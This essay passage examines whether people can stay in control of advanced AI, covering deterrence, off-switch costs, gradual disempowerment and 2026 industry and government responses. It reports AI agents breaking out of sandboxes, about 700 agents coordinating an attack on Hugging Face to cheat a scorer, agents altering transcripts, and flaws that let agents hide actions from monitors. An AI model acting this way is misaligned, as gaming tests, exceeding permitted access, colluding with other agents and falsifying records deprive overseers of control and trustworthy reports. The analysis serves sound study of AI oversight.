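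Now suppose the generous state instead pays its people a fixed amount, which starts at 20% of output and doesn't rise. The payment soon becomes a tiny part of its growing economy. After t years, its economy as a fraction of its rival's is

0.8 + 0.2 / 1.3ᵗ

It never falls below 80%. A state could therefore support its people at a decent standard forever and remain almost as strong as its rival. It would fall far behind only if it gave them a large fixed share of its growing income.

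A state with an economy 20% smaller might still lose a war, especially if it also spent less on weapons in the early years, when support costs the most. But generous states won't necessarily lose. They have a serious problem if the support is expensive compared with growth, or if a small early lead is enough to win.

If growth eventually slows because land and energy run short, as Barnett expects, supporting people would stop getting cheaper relative to the rest of the economy. The Scientific American article expresses the hope that machines, which don't need oxygen or food, might use the energy and minerals of the outer solar system and leave the Earth to people.

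## Can people coordinate and stay in control?

People benefit from property and public payments only while courts, police forces and governments enforce their claims to them. People run all of these institutions today. AI systems can't hold office or own land, and they run on chips in buildings that people own, supply with electricity and can shut down. When humans arrived, other species had no comparable power over them, such as the ability to pass laws or cut off hunters' supplies.

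The best argument for a lasting human advantage is that people don't need to be smarter than machines if they keep control of the law, the hardware and the off switch, and act together when they need to use them.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They see AI as a tool that people can also keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They write about *capability* (what a system can do) and *power* (how far it can change its surroundings) rather than intelligence. A program that predicted share prices perfectly would be highly capable, but it would have no power over the market until somebody gave it money and a trading account.

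Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more and more of their working time controlling it. The methods they list include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker stops an activity automatically when it passes some limit. American stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall 7% in a day, even if nobody knows why. A firm that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers could likewise set a limit of $50,000 a day. However clever the agent is, it couldn't spend more unless it found a way to change the limit.

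In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI system that rewrote its own software would still need a licence to practise medicine. They also think people can control AI even when its goals are wrong, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

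That looks too confident after a test in September 2026, in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments where it trains its models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across barriers between them. A spending limit or a network barrier is outside the AI system, but it is still software, and capable AI can find mistakes in software. Laws and locked doors are harder to get round this way. OpenAI could repair the flaws because it had looked for them, and it said it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have hidden from its monitors.

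Other critics accept the distinction between capability and power but doubt that people will withhold power from capable AI. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects the pursuit of profit and the race between the United States and China to overcome the obstacles that slow adoption. A company that buys a brilliant AI agent has a reason to give it a large budget. *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may well be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies.

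Competition can also punish recklessness. In 2023, California suspended the permit of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. But Cruise's failure happened in plain view on a public road, and a regulator already had the power to stop the cars. Neither is true of an AI agent that makes slightly dishonest deals inside a private company.

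### The price of switching off

An off switch is useful only if people can tolerate the disruption of shutting the system down. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Although these were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Suppose the operators of an AI system see a 1% chance that it will do $10 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If switching the system off while they investigate costs $10 million, they should do it. But if banks, hospitals and power grids have come to depend on the system and a shutdown costs $1 billion, switching it off is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 10%. The operators would then have reason to keep running the system despite a warning that would have justified a shutdown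 earlier.

Society could rely less on any single AI system by running several unrelated ones, or by keeping staff who can still do the work by hand. But both cost money every year, and a competitor who skips them can charge less.

To switch a system off, somebody must also notice the problem and control the machine it runs on. A system with a goal may have a reason to prevent both, and one that had copied itself to other people's computers would be much harder to stop. For now, the most capable models need so many advanced chips that they could run in only a few places.

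### Directing an expert who knows more

Weaker parties often direct stronger ones. Patients hire surgeons whose work they don't understand, shareholders who know little about a business employ the people who run it, and elected politicians give orders to generals. In economics, the party who delegates work is the *principal* and the party who does it is the *agent*, whether or not the agent is an AI system. The agent may want something different from the principal and usually knows more about the work, so the principal has to set incentives that make honest work the agent's best option.

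Suppose a manager could steal an amount G from the owners. If they catch her, she gains nothing and loses L, which includes her job and reputation. If q is the chance that they catch her, stealing doesn't pay as long as

q ≥ G / (G + L)

If G is $1 million and L is $5 million, the owners need to catch only one theft in six. They can do that by hiring reasonably good auditors, even if they don't understand the business as well as she does. This is why owners don't normally lose their companies to employees who are cleverer than they are.

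All three numbers could get worse for the owners if the manager were an AI system far more capable than they are. If it hid its actions so well that auditors caught only 5% of thefts, L would have to be 19 times G to deter it. If it controlled more money and could take $20 million, the owners would need to catch 80% of thefts with the same L. L is also hard to determine for an AI system, which has no reputation to lose and cannot be imprisoned. Its developer could retrain or delete it, but that threat would deter it only if its goals gave it a reason to avoid being retrained or deleted.

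Developers also have methods that no employer has. They can record everything an AI system does and test copies of it in a thousand invented situations to see whether it ever steals. They can also use other AI systems as auditors. If two auditors each miss 10% of thefts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If both are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they still miss 10%, and they could let every theft through if they helped the thief.

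A principal's control also depends on how easily the principal can judge the work. A patient can tell whether her tooth still hurts without knowing any dentistry, but voters can't easily tell whether an AI system's 30-year economic plan is the best available, even after following it for ten years.

Legal authority alone doesn't keep people in control of those who act for them. The Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their title for decades after their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, had taken over the army and the royal lands. In 751, the last Merovingian was still the lawful king, but no one powerful depended on him any more, and the mayor, Pepin the Short, sent him to a monastery and became king himself.

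### How control could slip away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people in general could end up like those kings without any AI system rebelling. The argument starts from the premise that people influence an economy, a state or a culture both on purpose, by voting, buying and protesting, and because it can't run without them.

Employers have to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, so they can't ignore everyone at once. Even ideas depend on people. A song or a religion survives only if people keep passing it on, so one that killed all its followers would die out.

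AI could take over each of these roles. Companies could then produce without workers and increasingly sell to other companies run by AI. States could tax machines and use them to enforce the law, which is the danger that the intelligence curse describes. If AI systems wrote most of the news and were many people's closest companions, ideas could spread because AI systems repeated them, whether or not those ideas benefited people.

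People would still have votes and money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to count for less. They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby for laws that favour machines, and AI-written media could make those laws seem reasonable. They think people could lose their influence permanently, even without a single dramatic advance in AI.

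People could lose control to AI even if nobody wants that, because competition rewards whoever hands over decisions first. A manager who spends a day studying each recommendation from an AI system may lose customers to a rival who accepts each one within a minute. A general whose AI systems wait for human approval may lose to one whose systems act without it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart of a narrower version, in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. The paper classes this risk as unintentional and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from how society uses AI and supports people, rather than from the design of any one system.

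### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that loyal AI systems would warn their users. If every person had a very intelligent adviser that acted only in their interest, people could all see the danger and avoid it.

But everyone can follow good advice and still end up worse off. Suppose ten companies compete, and each can add $3 million to its profit by letting AI make decisions without human review. Each company that does this weakens public oversight of the economy, which does $1 million of harm to each of the ten owners. An owner therefore gains a net $2 million by removing human review, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each gains $3 million and loses $10 million. A loyal adviser would recommend removing review, and would add that all ten would be better off with an enforceable agreement to keep it. The objection is therefore right only if people can make and enforce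 such agreements.

Another reply is that states already look after many people whose work they don't need. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, and Norway shares its oil income although the oil industry employs few of its citizens. But pensioners vote, they have working relatives, and everyone else expects to grow old. These cases suggest that good institutions can keep supporting people for some time after their work is no longer needed. They don't show that those institutions would survive if almost nobody's work were needed and AI systems also did the governing.

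*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because millions of people who lost their jobs would still have votes, and they could use them to tax or restrict AI long before they became powerless. Companies might also cut their spending on AI if their customers had no money. If adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people would have decades to notice what was happening and respond.

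Kulveit and colleagues call for research, international coordination, regulation and ways to strengthen human influence, and they don't claim that the process is unstoppable. Nobody has measured how much of the good that governments do depends on their need for people, and the evidence from oil states is mixed. The argument is a plausible account of how humans could lose control rather than a forecast, and it is more convincing about the incentives than about how people would react to them.

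### How well do AI agents coordinate?

If AI systems cooperated better than people do, human institutions would be less of an advantage. AI systems can exchange messages in seconds, and copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to interpret a situation the same way. The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case so far of a large group of AI agents working together without permission.

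On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat on these tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had exchanged over a thousand. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

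By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find out how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

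The group was also organised. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that started with this coordinator. The agents agreed on words for claiming a job, objecting to a plan and telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own score, because the results would help the rest. The sacrifice was often small, since recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues think even a single long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved what the group did.

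But the group also made large mistakes. Agents duplicated each other's work, and their attempts to share equipment sometimes broke down into conflict. Their worst mistake was a shared belief that the scorer would check how they had got their answers as well as the answers themselves. They had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, but before the attack, most of the activity on the message board went into getting past this check, which did not exist. The attack produced little that would have helped them fool the scorer, and activity fell sharply once the agents coordinating it stopped running.

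Groups of AI agents can act together quickly, but they can also all make the same mistake. Kirgis and colleagues saw a smaller example of poor group work in their research experiments, where agents responded to criticism from AI reviewers by adding caveats instead of correcting the flaws.

Agreement among copies of a model matters most for secrecy and refusal. People who plan a crime together have to worry that somebody will talk. If each of 700 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody did would be less than one in a thousand. Copies don't decide independently, so if one is willing to take part, most of the others probably are too. An excerpt in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, but such refusals were rare. The similarity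 can also help people, because retraining a model to refuse changes every copy.

The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to take power from anyone, and they left a detailed record. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand transcripts. Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, though only in small ways, to fool the scorer rather than people. Even small alterations are worrying, because records are one of the main advantages developers have over ordinary employers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a "major warning shot" and says it might be the last one people get.

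The three researchers needed OpenAI's permission for their investigation and spent only six days at the company. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter in the forum discussion objected to these terms and wanted the kind of access given to American air accident investigators, who can demand evidence by law.

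### What AI companies gave up in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

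In these cases, people exercised control by noticing dangerous behaviour, stopping profitable work and repairing some of the faults. But that control was limited, because the pauses were short and OpenAI chose when to end them. If AI's abilities double every four months, as METR's time horizons have, a company that makes no progress for 11 days ends up only about 6% below where it would have been. After six months without progress, it would be at about a third of that level. OpenAI's willingness to accept the first loss is weak evidence of whether it would accept the second while rivals kept going. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August slowdown with a competitor that was speeding up.

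Monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches, an expense that a less careful rival could avoid. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. At the average rate of the July message board, agents would exchange almost 600 messages in that hour. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That would be faster, but it would work only if the defending models did not side with the models they were meant to stop.

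In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more flaws in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

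Anthropic's record shows the effect of competition more clearly. In February 2026, it removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic faced the same choice as the ten company owners, because a company that stops alone bears the whole loss and removes only part of the danger. A promise that applies only to the leader gives no protection when the race is close, which is when companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

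In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators would make it harder to hide problems but wouldn't slow anyone down, and neither company committed to slowing down alone.

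### What governments agreed

Companies can make binding promises to one another only if somebody enforces them, and governments are the obvious enforcers. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

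The agreement gained some detail on 3 December, when officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Missing a date also breaks no law, though it damages a company's reputation and perhaps loses it some goodwill in Washington.

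Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The US and China nevertheless agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI, which the US calls a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

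If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a warning channel between the two governments could keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. As of mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington and Moscow set up a similar hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It made accidental war less likely, but both sides went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

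Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point Bessent spoke of any military decision, and at another only of major operations, which would leave smaller ones to machines. In its own summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The agreement is a real limit on handing decisions to AI in the area where the pressure to do so is strongest. But it is very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds.

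Countries have kept difficult agreements before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they stopped making nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, scientists could measure them in the air, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI has no substitute that offers the same profits or military advantages, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a gas in the atmosphere.

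Advanced chips are easier to control than software because only a few companies can make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in other countries (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes the Chinese reaction). Governments can therefore restrict AI hardware even abroad. So far, the United States has used these controls to stay ahead of China, but governments could also use them to enforce an agreement to slow down.
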